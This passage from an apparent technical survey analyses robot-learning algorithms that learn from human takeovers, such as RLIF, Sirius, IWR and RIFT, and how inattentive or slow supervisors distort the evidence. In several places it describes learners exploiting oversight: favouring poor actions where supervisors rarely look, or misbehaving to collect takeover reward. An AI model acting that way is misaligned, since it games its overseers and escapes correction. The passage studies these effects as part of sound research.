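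A mistake can also be too brief to correct. In *Robot Learning on the Job*, Liu, Nasiriany and colleagues (2022) observed that their operator took an average of two seconds to react to a robot arm's mistakes, during which the arm made about 15 further actions. If the arm jerks and recovers within one second, the supervisor may see the jerk and strongly disapprove, but a takeover would come too late to help. Closer attention does not solve this, so this kind of mistake may never lead to a takeover, however often it happens.

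Reaction time also matters for faults that last longer, because a supervisor who has not taken over at a given step may not have reacted yet. With a two-second delay, an algorithm has to wait about 15 steps before it can count a step as one that the supervisor let pass. It therefore cannot conclude anything from the absence of a takeover in the last 15 steps of a recording.

Some learners make it harder for the supervisor to react in time. Peng and colleagues tested a version of their algorithm in which the learner chose its actions partly at random. Its supervisors reported that the simulated car oscillated and that they struggled to respond when it suddenly drove toward the side of the road. The trained policy reached its destination in 20% of test runs, compared with 73% for the version without randomness. Randomness may also have harmed the learning itself, so late reactions may not explain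 the whole difference.

A learner may pass an obstacle on the right when the supervisor would have passed it equally well on the left. If a gap-rule supervisor does not take over, this shows that the value gap was within the margin, but not that the supervisor prefers the right. Training a policy to copy the learner's action can also cause problems if other recordings show the supervisor going left. A policy that outputs a single steering angle and minimises squared error will output an angle between the two, so with equal numbers of examples at 30° left and 30° right, it drives straight into the obstacle.

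A supervisor who follows a distance rule violates the premise that they judge by the learner's intended value function. Clear instructions can make that premise more plausible. For example, Peng and colleagues told participants the goal of each task and how the simulator would score success.

When no action can prevent a bad outcome, the conclusion can mislead even if all five premises hold. In the skid described earlier, a supervisor following the gap rule lets the learner continue with an action worth only 28. An algorithm that assumes an absolute rule with a threshold of 50 would wrongly conclude that this action was worth at least 50.

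A supervisor who waits before taking over violates the assumption that the same rule applies at every step. A supervisor who sees a gripper miss its target may already think the action was a mistake, but hold back to see whether the robot tries again. If the robot fails again and the supervisor takes over, an algorithm can assign some of the blame to the first miss. If the second attempt succeeds, the supervisor does not take over, and the recording contains no sign that the supervisor disapproved of the first attempt.

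The meaning of inaction also varies between people. Spencer and colleagues point to earlier work on trainers who could reward or punish an agent at any time. Some trainers mostly praise and others mostly criticize, and an algorithm can learn a trainer's habit and use it to interpret their inaction. A takeover can only express disapproval, so the corresponding habit is how readily a person takes over. Liu and colleagues had one operator per task, and warn that their results may reflect that person's skill, familiarity with the system and tolerance of risk.

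### How inattention changes the evidence

Real supervisors satisfy the premises only some of the time, so the conclusion should be a probability. Suppose that 20% of a learner's actions are poor, and that the supervisor takes over at 80% of the poor actions and at 5% of the acceptable ones. Bayes' rule gives the chance that a non-intervened action was poor:

$$P(\text{poor} \mid \text{no takeover}) = \frac{0.2 \times 0.2}{0.2 \times 0.2 + 0.8 \times 0.95} = \frac{0.04}{0.80} = 5\%$$

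Suppose the supervisor watches only half the time, at random, and never takes over while looking away. They then take over at 40% of poor actions and 2.5% of acceptable ones. The table shows what happens in 1,000 steps.

| Supervisor | What they did | Poor actions | Acceptable actions | Chance that the action was poor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always watching | Took over | 160 | 40 | 80% |
| Always watching | Did not take over | 40 | 760 | 5% |
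| Watching half the time | Took over | 80 | 20 | 80% |
| Watching half the time | Did not take over | 120 | 780 | 13% |

Inattention makes the absence of a takeover weaker evidence that an action was acceptable, but it does not change the evidence from a takeover. A takeover can happen only while the supervisor is watching, so it is 16 times as likely at a poor action as at an acceptable one, whether the supervisor watches all the time or only some of it. When an inattentive supervisor does not take over, they may have judged the action and let it continue, or they may not have seen it. If they never watched, the chance that a non-intervened action was poor would be 20%, the same as the rate among all actions.

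A long stretch without a takeover may add less evidence than its length suggests. Suppose that each stretch of five steps is entirely poor or entirely acceptable, and that the supervisor watches either all of it or none of it. After five steps without a takeover, the chance that the stretch was poor is about 12%, only slightly lower than the 13% after one step. A supervisor who watches a poor stretch almost always takes over at some point, so nearly all the poor stretches without a takeover are ones that nobody watched. An algorithm that treated the supervisor's attention as independent from step to step would estimate the chance after five steps at about 2%.

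Takeovers keep their full strength as evidence of poor actions only if the supervisor is equally likely to look away from poor and acceptable actions. People might instead relax after a long smooth run and miss the failure that ends it. If they watched a quarter of the poor actions and half of the acceptable ones, the probability that an action was poor would be 67% after a takeover and 17% without one. Brief slips have a similar effect. If the supervisor always watched but half the poor actions ended too quickly to correct, the probabilities would be 67% and 14%, because justified takeovers would become rarer while needless ones stayed as common as before.

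### What algorithms do with these steps

Algorithms use non-intervened steps in very different ways. Besides those already described, Intervention Weighted Regression (IWR) and Sirius imitate these steps at a chosen weight. Mandlekar, Xu and colleagues (2020) developed IWR for robot arms in *Human-in-the-Loop Imitation Learning using Remote Teleoperation*, and Liu and colleagues built Sirius. Peng and colleagues' algorithm, proxy value propagation, estimates a value for each non-intervened step from what happened next.

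| Algorithm | Treatment of a non-intervened step | What the treatment assumes | What happens if the assumption fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| HG-DAgger | Discards it | Nothing about why the supervisor did not step in | No false labels, but the information is lost in any case |
| EIL | Keeps its score at or below a threshold, unless a takeover follows shortly | An attentive, prompt supervisor with a fixed standard | Faults that the supervisor missed count as good enough |
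| RLIF | Gives it no penalty, unless a takeover follows at the next step | Worse behaviour leads to more takeovers, wherever it occurs | Faults in poorly watched situations cost the learner little |
| MILE | Makes "no takeover" more probable under its model | The formula correctly describes the supervisor | Inattention looks like trust in the robot |
| IWR | Imitates it, usually at reduced weight | Most of the learner's actions are worth repeating | The learner practises its own mistakes |
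| Sirius | Imitates it, usually at reduced weight, unless a takeover follows within 15 steps | As for IWR, and faults lead to takeovers within 15 steps | The learner copies faults that the supervisor missed or caught late |
| Proxy value propagation | Estimates its value from the next state | Supervisors act well, and the states where they do so are worth reaching | Value spreads from bad examples, or toward avoidable trouble |

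HG-DAgger relies on none of the five premises for these steps, so a supervisor's inattention cannot give the steps false labels, though it can still reduce the number of corrections in the data.

EIL depends most strictly on the premises because it applies a separate constraint to each step. In the example with the half-attentive supervisor, 120 of the 900 steps without an intervention are poor. EIL would label all of them as good enough, except those that fall just before a takeover. Its constraint is otherwise a suitable use of a bound, because it does not require the learner to repeat the action.

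Luo and colleagues give a reward of −1 to the step before a takeover and 0 to every other step. An action with a reward of 0 can still have a low value, because reinforcement learning adds up later rewards. If the discount factor is 0.99, an action that leads to a takeover 15 steps later has a value of −0.86. RLIF can therefore handle late takeovers, whether the supervisor reacted slowly or chose to wait. However, harmless steps between the action and the takeover also receive low values, and the learner needs other runs through similar states to discover what it should have done differently.

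RLIF can also work with an inattentive supervisor if the inattention is evenly spread. When the supervisor watches half the time, the average penalty falls from 0.8 to 0.4 for a poor action and from 0.05 to 0.025 for an acceptable one. In Luo and colleagues' idealised analysis, where the learner's reward depends only on whether a takeover occurs, halving every average penalty does not change which policies are best, although the learner may need more data to find them.

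Uneven attention is more harmful to RLIF. Where the supervisor looks only one time in twenty, a poor action has an average penalty of 0.04, which is less than the 0.05 for an acceptable action under constant supervision. The learner therefore has a reason to prefer poor actions in places where the supervisor rarely looks.

MILE scores a step without a takeover by how probable it was that none would occur, much as a statistician treats a censored lifespan. But its formula leaves out the possibility that the supervisor was not watching. Suppose it gives a takeover a probability of 99.9%, and none occurs because the supervisor was looking away. The step then adds 6.9 to the sum in the loss, which training can reduce by making the mental model predict better behaviour from the robot. If the formula also included a 50% chance that the supervisor was looking away, the takeover probability would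 be about 50%, and the step would add only 0.7. Adjusting the mental model to fit an event unrelated to the supervisor's beliefs would then reduce the loss much less.

### Imitation at a chosen weight: IWR and Sirius

Mandlekar and colleagues include the learner's steps to keep the new policy close to the old one, not because they consider each step good. They worry that a policy trained only on corrections may change so much between rounds that it makes new mistakes in states the corrections do not cover. Imitating the learner's recent actions limits this change, so the new policy tends to return to the places where the supervisor has shown what to do.

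Equal weight for every step would let the learner's actions dominate, because there are usually many more of them. IWR therefore draws half of each training batch from the supervisor's steps and half from the learner's. If the supervisor was in control for 1,000 steps and the learner for 9,000, each of the supervisor's steps counts nine times as much as one of the learner's. In general the factor is

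$$\alpha = \frac{|\mathcal{D}_R|}{|\mathcal{D}_I|}$$

where $|\mathcal{D}_R|$ is the number of steps under the robot's control and $|\mathcal{D}_I|$ the number under the supervisor's. Mandlekar and colleagues concentrate on manipulation tasks with bottlenecks, such as the moment when a coffee pod has to enter its holder. They reason that people tend to step in when the robot has trouble entering a bottleneck and hand back control once it is through, so the timing of takeovers shows which actions matter most.

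In simulated tests of IWR, one person supervised a robot arm that threaded a rod through a ring, and three people supervised one that loaded a coffee machine. Everyone started with 30 demonstrations and then supervised three rounds. The table shows average success rates over three training runs, using the best version of the policy from each run.

| Training method | Threading | Coffee machine |
|---|---|---|
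| Initial demonstrations only | 58% | 52% |
| More full demonstrations | 77% | 65% |
| HG-DAgger | 75% | 70% |
| IWR without balanced batches | 75% | – |
| IWR | 87% | 88% |

Including the learner's steps improved the final threading result only when Mandlekar and colleagues also balanced the batches. They then trained IWR on the recordings collected with HG-DAgger, and it reached 87% on threading and 86% on the coffee machine, so its advantage does not depend on having collected better recordings. The result does not show that the supervisors approved of the learner's steps, since the steps could have helped simply by keeping the policy stable.

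IWR also imitates the steps just before a takeover, which are the most likely to contain the mistake. Liu and colleagues address this in Sirius by dividing the data into four classes: full demonstrations, takeovers, the 15 steps before each takeover, and the remaining robot steps. The 15 steps reflect the operator's reaction time, whereas EIL's 15 steps were based on how far ahead the car planned.

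For each class $c$, Sirius compares its actual share of the data, $P(c)$, with a target share, $P^*(c)$. Every step in the class then has the weight

$$w = \frac{P^*(c)}{P(c)}$$

Liu and colleagues set the target share to one half for takeovers and zero for the steps just before them. Demonstrations keep their actual share, and the other robot steps get the rest. The data shares in the example below are invented. The IWR column follows Liu and colleagues' description, in which IWR puts everything except takeovers into a single class.

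| Class | Share of the data | Target share in Sirius | Weight in Sirius | Weight in IWR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations | 20% | 20% | 1 | 0.56 |
| Takeovers | 10% | 50% | 5 | 5 |
| 15 steps before takeovers | 5% | 0% | 0 | 0.56 |
| Other robot steps | 65% | 30% | 0.46 | 0.56 |

Sirius did better than IWR on two simulated and two real tasks with a robot arm. When Liu and colleagues merged any of the special classes with the ordinary robot steps, performance fell on both simulated tasks. The result for the steps before takeovers suggests that imitating them was worse than imitating the robot's other steps, as one would expect if takeovers follow mistakes. The real-robot comparison is less certain because it used only one training run per method and 32 attempts per policy.

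Imitation was fairly safe in these experiments because the operator monitored the robot constantly and together they completed the task every time. The recordings therefore contained no failed episodes, and no actions to copy from states where the task could no longer be completed. If the supervisor were less attentive, Sirius would give the missed faults the same weight as the robot's good actions, unless a takeover followed within 15 steps.

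Liu and colleagues also found that they could discard many of the runs with few takeovers without making the learner worse. They limited the memory to 500 runs and discarded those with the fewest takeovers first. The resulting policies matched or beat those trained on all the data (over 3,000 runs on one task and over 1,600 on the other) and reached a 90% success rate in half the training time. Runs with few takeovers may be repetitive, but this rule also keeps the most corrections, so the experiment does not show how much each factor mattered.

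### Proxy value propagation

Peng and colleagues' algorithm learns a proxy value for each action, which stands in for the action value because the learner receives no reward from the task. The algorithm neither imitates the non-intervened steps nor labels them as good. While the supervisor is in control, it records the supervisor's action and the one the learner would have taken. It trains the proxy value toward +1 for the supervisor's action and −1 for the learner's. If the two actions are identical, the labels cancel out and pull the proxy value toward 0.

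The non-intervened steps have no label, so the algorithm estimates their values from what happened next. It uses temporal-difference learning, which adjusts the value of an action to agree with the value of the state that follows. With no reward to add, the target is

$$Q(s,a) \approx \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a')$$

Suppose the learner takes three steps and the supervisor then takes over with an action labelled +1. With a discount factor of 0.9, the third step has a target of 0.9, the second 0.81 and the first 0.73. Value therefore spreads backwards from the states where the supervisor acted to the states that lead there.

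This formula gives the step just before a takeover a high value, whereas RLIF penalizes it. The formula assumes that the learner will choose the best action in the next state, which is now the supervisor's rescue. That is reasonable if the learner has learned the rescue and the trouble does no lasting harm. But the formula gives the learner little reason to avoid the trouble.

Peng and colleagues considered using the labels as rewards, but the learner's overridden action never takes effect, so nobody knows which state it would have led to. That leaves only the reward of +1 for the supervisor's actions. In a preliminary experiment with such rewards, the policy failed to learn the task. They explain that the learner can collect more reward by behaving badly, because the supervisor then always takes control.

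In Peng and colleagues' main experiment, a person used a keyboard to supervise a simulated car in heavy traffic. After about 40,000 steps, the policy reached its destination in 86% of test runs on new roads, compared with 22% without temporal-difference learning. In another driving simulator, discarding the steps where the person did not intervene reduced success from 73% to 33%. Peng and colleagues report the variation between runs only for the full method, so the exact size of these differences is uncertain, but both suggest that the steps without intervention were useful.

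Steps without a takeover can be useful even if the supervisor was not paying attention, because they show how the car responds to each action. A missed fault is not labeled as good, but inattention can still distort its value. If nobody prevents a crash and the episode ends there, the usual target is 0, because there is no reward and no next state to supply a value. The action that ended in the crash then ranks above any action that the supervisor overrode, which has a target of −1.

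The method also relies on good examples from the supervisor. Peng and colleagues assume that people always demonstrate desirable actions, and found that poor demonstrations damage learning. In the main experiment, the supervisor was in control for 37% of the steps, so the learner had examples of human driving from a large part of the task. A supervisor who took over only in emergencies would provide positive labels only for those moments, and value would spread backwards mainly to the actions that led to them.

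## What a policy that is never interrupted is worth

RLIF needs a supervisor who takes over at the right times but, unlike proxy value propagation, doesn't need one who acts well, because its learner never copies what the supervisor does after taking over. The learner's only objective is to avoid takeovers, so how well the resulting policy does the task depends on how much poor behaviour the supervisor allows without stepping in.

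### Takeovers as the only reward

Like DAgger, RLIF alternates between driving and training. A round has three steps:

1. The learner drives. The supervisor can take over at any step, drive for a few steps and return control, as often as necessary.
2. The algorithm gives a reward of −1 to the step just before each takeover and 0 to every other step, including those the supervisor drove.
3. It adds all the steps to the data and trains the policy on everything collected so far.

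The training method has to be off-policy, meaning it can learn from actions chosen by someone else. Luo and colleagues used RLPD, an existing off-policy method, without changing it. The method treats the supervisor's corrections as experience of what happens after certain actions, so a car can learn to slow down early even if its safety driver only ever brakes at the last moment.

As a check, Luo and colleagues ran the procedure on a six-by-six grid, which is small enough to compute action values exactly. After 20 rounds of five supervised runs, the learner took the best route from start to goal, although it never saw the task's reward. Unlike the rewards in many tasks, this one penalized almost any departure from the route, so a policy could hardly avoid takeovers without solving the task.

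### How tolerated gaps add up

Suppose that training succeeds and the value gap never exceeds the margin $\delta$. For simplicity, suppose also that the supervisor makes no random errors and compares the learner's action with the reference policy's choice. At step $t$ the gap is

$$g_t = V^{\text{ref}}(s_t) - Q^{\text{ref}}(s_t,a_t)$$

By the definition of action value, this equals $V^{\text{ref}}(s_t) - r_t - \gamma V^{\text{ref}}(s_{t+1})$ on average. If we multiply each gap by $\gamma^t$ and add them all up, every state value after the first appears twice with opposite signs and cancels. What remains is the performance-difference identity:

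$$\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t g_t\Big] = V^{\text{ref}}(s_0) - V^{\pi}(s_0)$$

The learner's total loss relative to the reference policy is the discounted sum of the gaps along its own path. For the car that waited forever at the edge of its lane, the gaps were 0.9 and their discounted sum was 9. If no gap exceeds $\delta$, the loss is at most $\delta(1+\gamma+\gamma^2+\dots) = \delta/(1-\gamma)$.

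With rewards between 0 and 1 and $\gamma = 0.99$, the highest possible total is 100, and a margin of 0.1 allows a loss of up to 10. Suppose a car earns 1 per step at full speed and 0.9 at a slightly lower speed, and its speed affects nothing else. One slow step followed by full speed is worth 99.9, compared with 100 for full speed throughout, so the gap does not exceed the margin and the supervisor never steps in. A car that always drives slowly therefore earns 90, losing the full 10 that the margin allows.

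The possible loss is larger when the supervisor compares the learner with a weaker standard than the reference policy. RLIF's takeover formula uses the supervisor's own action as the standard. If that action is worth 0.5 less than the reference policy's choice in the states the learner visits, the learner can fall 0.6 short of the reference policy at every step without exceeding the margin, and lose up to 60 of the 100.

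### RLIF's guarantee and its assumptions

Luo and colleagues prove a bound of the same form with one more factor. Let $V^*$ be the value of an optimal policy, $V^h$ that of the supervisor's policy and $V^{\tilde\pi}$ that of a policy that maximises RLIF's reward, all averaged over the task's starting states. Then

$$V^* - V^{\tilde\pi} \le \min\{V^* - V^{\text{ref}},\; V^* - V^h\} + \frac{\delta\epsilon}{1-\gamma}$$

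The learner therefore falls short of the better of the two policies by at most $\delta\epsilon/(1-\gamma)$. Here $\epsilon$ is the discounted share of steps at which the learner's action differs from the reference policy's, or from the supervisor's if that share is larger. The bound includes $\epsilon$ because the value gap is zero where the actions are the same. If the reference policy earns 95, the supervisor earns 88 and $\epsilon$ is 0.2, a margin $\delta$ of 0.1 guarantees that the learner earns at least 93.

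Nothing in training keeps $\epsilon$ small. The slow car differs from the reference policy at every step, so its $\epsilon$ is 1 and it loses the full 10. Two steering angles are almost never exactly equal, so $\epsilon$ is also close to 1 in most tasks with continuous actions.

The bound rests on several assumptions:

- A takeover depends only on the current state and action. It has probability $\beta$ after a fault and $1-\beta$ otherwise, with $\beta$ above 0.5.
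- A fault is a value gap above $\delta$ by either the reference policy's standard or the supervisor's own.
- Neither the reference policy nor the supervisor's own policy commits faults, so neither would ever trigger a takeover except by chance.
- The learner finds a policy that truly maximises the reward.
- The task never ends. The proof gives a reward of 1 for each step without a takeover instead of −1 for each takeover, and this makes no difference only if all runs are equally long. In a task that can end, a learner that expects many takeovers could reduce its penalties under the −1 version by crashing early.

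The assumption about the supervisor's own policy is the most restrictive. By the performance-difference identity, if a supervisor never commits a fault, the value of their policy falls below that of the reference policy by at most $\delta/(1-\gamma)$, which is 10 in the example. This excludes the supervisor that RLIF is meant for, who can judge driving far better than they can drive. A good manoeuvre may also have a low value under such a supervisor's own value function, because they could not complete it themselves. Then there may be no policy that avoids takeovers under both that value function and the reference policy's.

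Luo and colleagues conclude that RLIF is at least as good as DAgger, because their corresponding bound for DAgger compares the learner only with the supervisor. But a smaller upper bound on the loss does not show that the actual loss is smaller. Their comparison also treats DAgger as maximising RLIF's reward, which DAgger does not do.

### Policies that the signal cannot tell apart

With $\beta = 0.95$, a step without a fault has an average reward of −0.05, because the supervisor takes over needlessly one time in twenty. Over a long run with $\gamma = 0.99$, this adds up to −5. The full-speed car and the slow car both score −5, while a car that commits a fault at one step in ten scores −14. RLIF's reward thus separates policies that commit faults from those that do not, but it gives the learner no reason to prefer one faultless policy to another, and a larger margin makes more policies tie.

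The takeovers then can't determine which of the tied policies the learner ends up with. That may depend on the starting policy, the initial data or chance. RLPD also tends to favour the more random of two equally rewarded policies, because it is based on soft actor-critic, an algorithm that adds a bonus for varied actions.

A perfect copy of the supervisor is also part of the tie. In RLIF's simulations, the supervisor compares the learner's action with their own, so a learner that copies them never shows a gap. Even if the supervisor is very bad at the task, their copy scores −5, the same as an excellent policy. Takeovers alone therefore cannot explain why the learner became much better than its supervisor in the experiments.

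### Supervisors of different skill

Luo and colleagues presented these 2023 simulations at the ICLR conference in 2024. The tasks were turning a pen with a robotic hand and making a two-legged walker and a one-legged hopper move forward. The pen scores are percentage success rates. On the other two tasks, a strong policy scores about 100.

| Task | Supervisor's own score | RLIF, value-gap takeovers | RLIF, random takeovers | HG-DAgger |
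|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pen | 90 | 88 | 43 | 73 |
| Pen | 40 | 81 | 34 | 60 |
| Pen | 10 | 64 | 28 | 29 |
| Walker | 110 | 109 | 107 | 54 |
| Walker | 70 | 100 | 76 | 45 |
| Walker | 20 | 103 | 19 | 12 |
| Hopper | 110 | 109 | 94 | 80 |
| Hopper | 40 | 108 | 104 | 41 |
| Hopper | 15 | 108 | 75 | 25 |

With value-gap takeovers, RLIF's score in the walker and hopper tasks hardly depended on the supervisor's skill. In the pen task, the score was lower with less skilled supervisors, but the learner with the weakest supervisor still did far better than that supervisor.

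The learners started with 50 expert runs for the pen and hopper and 10 for the walker, with every step given a reward of 0, the highest possible. Behavioural cloning scored 54, 65 and 44 on the three tasks. The expert runs may help explain why random takeovers worked so well for the hopper, where RLIF scored 104 under a supervisor who scored 40. Random takeovers are timed without regard to the learner's faults, but the penalties fall on the learner's own actions and never on the expert runs, which encourages the learner to act like the experts.

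Good judgement by the supervisor matters as well. In an appendix, Luo and colleagues report walker scores for reference policies of three different qualities.

| Supervisor's own score | Reference policy scores 10 | Reference policy scores 60 | Reference policy scores 110 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 110 | 79 | 86 | 109 |
| 70 | 39 | 71 | 100 |
| 20 | 34 | 67 | 103 |

(The appendix labels the middle row 40, but its last figure matches the main results for the supervisor who scored 70.) The scores rose with the quality of the reference policy, so the expert runs cannot explain the whole result. A plausible explanation is that the expert runs supply good actions, while accurate judging keeps those actions from being penalized. Some of the figures are rough. The 79, for example, has a reported spread of 50 points either way.

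Some of RLIF's lead over HG-DAgger may come from the difference in takeover rules, because HG-DAgger's simulated supervisor followed a distance rule. With random takeovers, both methods averaged 67 on the walker, though RLIF kept a large lead on the hopper.

The value-gap rule also did not help every reinforcement learning algorithm. When Luo and colleagues tried implicit Q-learning with the best pen supervisor, it scored 43 under value-gap takeovers and 69 under random ones. On the walker it averaged 38 and 50, respectively. RLIF's results therefore depend on RLPD as well as on the takeover rule.

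### Peg insertion and cloth unfolding

Luo and colleagues also had a person supervise a real robot arm. Their stated aim was to confirm that their takeover model reflects real interventions. The arm had to fit a peg into a hole with a tolerance of 1.5 millimetres, guided by camera images, and, in a separate task, hook a piece of cloth and pull it open. Each attempt lasted at most five seconds, and the operator took control by touching a 3D mouse. Training began with five mediocre demonstrations per task. The arm inserted the peg in all 20 test attempts after six rounds, or about 20 minutes, and unfolded the cloth in 95% of attempts after seven rounds.

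These results show that RLIF can learn from a person's takeovers, but they do not test the value-gap rule. RLIF requires only that takeovers follow bad behaviour more often than good behaviour. An operator who stepped in whenever the peg missed the hole, or one with a fixed standard, would provide much the same penalties as one who compared action values. Testing the rule would require estimating the value gap at each step and checking whether it predicts when the operator takes over, which Luo and colleagues did not do.

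Peg insertion probably also leaves few ways to avoid takeovers without succeeding. An operator who wants the peg in the hole is unlikely to watch the arm hover above it for long. The same signal was less useful in a simulated cabinet-opening task, where Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026, *GAINS*) compared two versions of RLIF. One version only penalized takeovers, while the other also rewarded success and penalized safety violations. People decided when to take over, and a trained policy performed the corrections. The two versions did about equally well for the first 3,000 training steps, but then the performance of the version with only takeover penalties fell rapidly. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the learner mainly avoiding interventions, with no guidance toward the goal. People could take over at most five times per attempt, which may have weakened the signal further.

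### Adding a prior policy

A reward for success breaks the tie between policies, but it requires a way to detect success. Pronovost, Khetarpal and Srinivasa (2026), in *Robust Intervention Learning from Emergency Stop Interventions*, break the tie with an existing policy instead. They first released the paper in February 2026 and later revised it as *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions*. In their setting, the supervisor can only press a stop button, which ends the run. The supervisor gives the learner no corrective actions, only the time of the stop.

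The later title refers to a geometric picture of the tie. A policy can be described by the discounted share of time it spends on each state-action pair. Its rate of stops is a weighted sum of these shares, so the policies with the lowest rate form a flat face of the set of all policies. All policies on that face have the same takeover penalty.

Pronovost and colleagues prove that no method of choosing a policy from this face is best for every task. Every other policy on the face spends a different share of its time on at least one state-action pair than the chosen policy does, so a task that rewards or penalizes that pair can make the other policy better. Information about the task therefore has to come from somewhere other than the stops, unless the stops leave only policies that are nearly equally good.

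Their algorithm, Residual Intervention Fine-Tuning (RIFT), takes this information from a prior policy $\pi_0$, which may come from demonstrations, simulation or hand-written rules. It maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\big(-\phi(s_t,a_t) - \omega\, D_{\text{KL}}[\pi(s_t)\,\|\,\pi_0(s_t)]\big)\Big]$$

Here $\phi(s,a)$ is the probability that the supervisor stops the learner. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, $D_{\text{KL}}$, measures how far the learner's action probabilities are from the prior's, and $\omega$ is the weight on this divergence. With $\omega = 0$, the formula reduces to RLIF's objective.

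Suppose the prior policy drives fast 60% of the time, drives slowly 30% and swerves 10%, and the supervisor always stops a swerve. If an action has no effect on later states, the best policy gives each action a probability proportional to $\pi_0(a)\,e^{-\phi(a)/\omega}$. With $\omega = 0.1$, swerving becomes about 20,000 times less likely relative to the other actions, and the car drives fast 67% of the time and slowly 33%. RIFT nearly eliminates swerving but keeps the prior's two-to-one preference for driving fast, just as it would have kept a preference for driving slowly.

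RIFT's optimum always has a lower stop rate than the prior, unless the prior's is already the lowest possible. This does not guarantee success at the task, which depends on whether the prior's behavior is useful wherever the supervisor does not object.

### Which takeover rules lead toward the expert

Pronovost and colleagues also ask when a penalty for stops brings the learner closer to an expert's policy. They measure the distance by how poorly the learner's action probabilities match the expert's in the states the expert visits. Let $\mu^\pi(s,a)$ be the discounted share of time that the learner spends on a state-action pair, and $\mu^E(s,a)$ the expert's share. A small penalty for stops reduces the distance if

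$$\sum_{s,a}\phi(s,a)\,\big[\mu^\pi(s,a) - \mu^E(s,a)\big] > 0$$

The sum is the rate at which the supervisor stops the learner minus the rate at which the same supervisor would stop the expert. The condition therefore holds if the first rate is higher.

Many rules pass this test. Under a gap rule with optimal values, an optimal expert never shows a gap, so the rule passes for any learner that the supervisor ever stops. A rule based on states alone, such as HG-DAgger's permitted set, passes if the learner leaves the set more often than the expert does. Random stops fail because they affect the learner and the expert equally. A supervisor who stopped the robot whenever it was about to succeed would push the learner away from the expert. So learning that moves toward the expert is not evidence that the supervisor followed a gap rule.

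The result describes only the direction of a small change. It does not guarantee that repeated training ends at the expert's policy, and a large penalty could move the learner past the point where the distance stops falling.

### Landing under an emergency stop

Most of the experiments used Lunar Lander and a gap rule with margins of 5, 3 and 1. The discount factor was 0.99, so these margins allow total losses of up to 500, 300 and 100. Success requires a total reward of only 200, so even the strictest margin allows poor policies.

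The learner started from a prior policy, cloned from demonstrations, that landed successfully about half the time. RIFT had a higher success rate than RLIF at all three margins, and its advantage was greatest when the stops were least informative. RLIF started from the same prior policy, but training without the divergence term erased much of what that policy could do.

Pronovost and colleagues then used rules based only on the lander's position and speed. Both methods learned to avoid stops, but the lander trained with RLIF stayed away from the ground, while the one trained with RIFT usually landed. The RIFT lander sometimes crashed under a rule about horizontal movement alone, because that rule did not penalise crashes. In Half Cheetah, a simulated running robot bounced up and down and moved forward slowly when trained with RLIF, and ran faster when trained with RIFT.

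Two of the rules, both based on vertical speed, would have stopped the expert too, which violates RLIF's assumption that the supervisor's own policy never triggers a takeover. RIFT still learned to land. It approached more slowly than the expert and sometimes circled back for a second attempt.

Late and missed stops harmed RLIF much more than they harmed RIFT, whereas needless stops harmed RIFT more. The table gives success rates in Lunar Lander.

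| Supervisor | RLIF | RIFT |
|---|---|---|
| No delay | 62% | 99% |
| Stops 32 steps late | 1% | 99% |
| No mistakes | 66% | 99% |
| Misses 99% of the steps that call for a stop | 20% | 95% |
| Stops about 90% of good runs needlessly | 67% | 91% |
| Stops about 99% of good runs needlessly | 59% | 61% |

Many of RLIF's figures are uncertain by about ±20 percentage points. Missed stops reduce the average penalty, but it still falls in the right places. A needless stop also ends the run, so the learner never sees the states that would have followed. This is probably why needless stops were the only disturbance that removed RIFT's advantage.

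The prior policy has to contain information that the stops do not. When Pronovost and colleagues trained a prior on the stop penalty itself, it also landed about half the time, but RIFT with that prior did no better than RLIF. A random prior made the learner worse than using no prior. With $\omega = 100$, the learner stayed close to the prior and did not improve. For useful priors, an $\omega$ within a factor of ten of the best value was usually good enough, and the best value was higher when the stops were less informative.

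If the algorithm treats a stop as the true end of the task, the learner loses all later reward, and that loss can outweigh everything else. In one test, the stop penalty was zero, so the learner should have kept to the prior policy, but it still learned to avoid stops and its success rate collapsed. RIFT therefore estimates the value of the state after the stop as if the run had continued.

The comparison probably understates what RLIF can do, because the version tested here lacked the expert runs and corrections that Luo and colleagues gave theirs. The experiments also used only programs as supervisors. In the main tests, the same optimal policy supplied both the demonstrations for the prior and the values that triggered the stops, so the two were consistent. A prior trained on one person's driving might be less consistent with stops from another person who has different standards.

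## Do people take over when the value gap is large?

Simulated supervisors follow a gap rule because they are programmed to, but researchers have only recently begun to collect data on whether people do. If the rule fits people well, the value gap at a step should predict whether the supervisor takes over there. The gap should also be positive at takeovers, since the supervisor's action is supposed to be the better one. Finally, the margin that triggers a takeover should stay steady across states, across the people whose recordings an algorithm pools, and across the stages of training.

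Testing these models requires people's action values, which researchers cannot observe directly. They can instead use values from a policy trained to do the task well. The test then checks jointly whether people follow a gap rule and whether their action values roughly match the policy's.

### Takeovers follow lost progress

The most direct test so far comes from Teegavarapu and colleagues. Eight people, all familiar with operating robots remotely, each supervised a simulated arm while it learned three manipulation tasks. They watched two camera views and took control with a 3D mouse. The 24 training runs produced about 2,000 attempts and 200,000 steps, and people controlled the arm for about 40,000 of those steps. For each task, the researchers also trained a reference policy and its value function, using a reward given only for success.

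They first divided the value of the robot's action by the value of the reference policy's action in the same state. If people followed a gap rule, this ratio would be lower at takeovers than elsewhere. It was nearly the same. They then measured progress, the change in state value over the last $k$ steps:

$$V^*(s_t) - V^*(s_{t-k})$$

Progress was lower before takeovers than at other times, for every participant and every task. In the plotted runs, the value had levelled off or fallen before the person stepped in.

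The first comparison differs from the gap rule only in that it compares the robot's action with the reference policy's choice rather than with what the supervisor would have done. The recordings do not contain the supervisor's action for steps where nobody took over, so the rule as written could not be tested on these data.

### Why a one-step gap misses a stall

Suppose a robot earns a reward of 1 when it finishes a task and nothing before, with a discount factor of 0.99. A state $n$ steps from the goal is then worth $0.99^n$, which is 0.37 at 100 steps. If the robot idles for one step and then does everything right, it finishes one step later, so idling is worth 1% less than the best action.

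The gap stays the same however long the robot stands still, as it did for the car that waited at the edge of its lane. After 30 idle steps, the state still has a value of 0.37, and one more idle step still loses 1% of that value. Under RLIF's 3% ratio, standing still would therefore never count as a fault, even if the robot never moved again.

A person watching would probably compare the robot's position with where it should be by now. After thirty good steps, it would have been 70 steps from the goal, where the value is 0.49. The shortfall of 0.13 is easy to notice, although each step added only a little to it.

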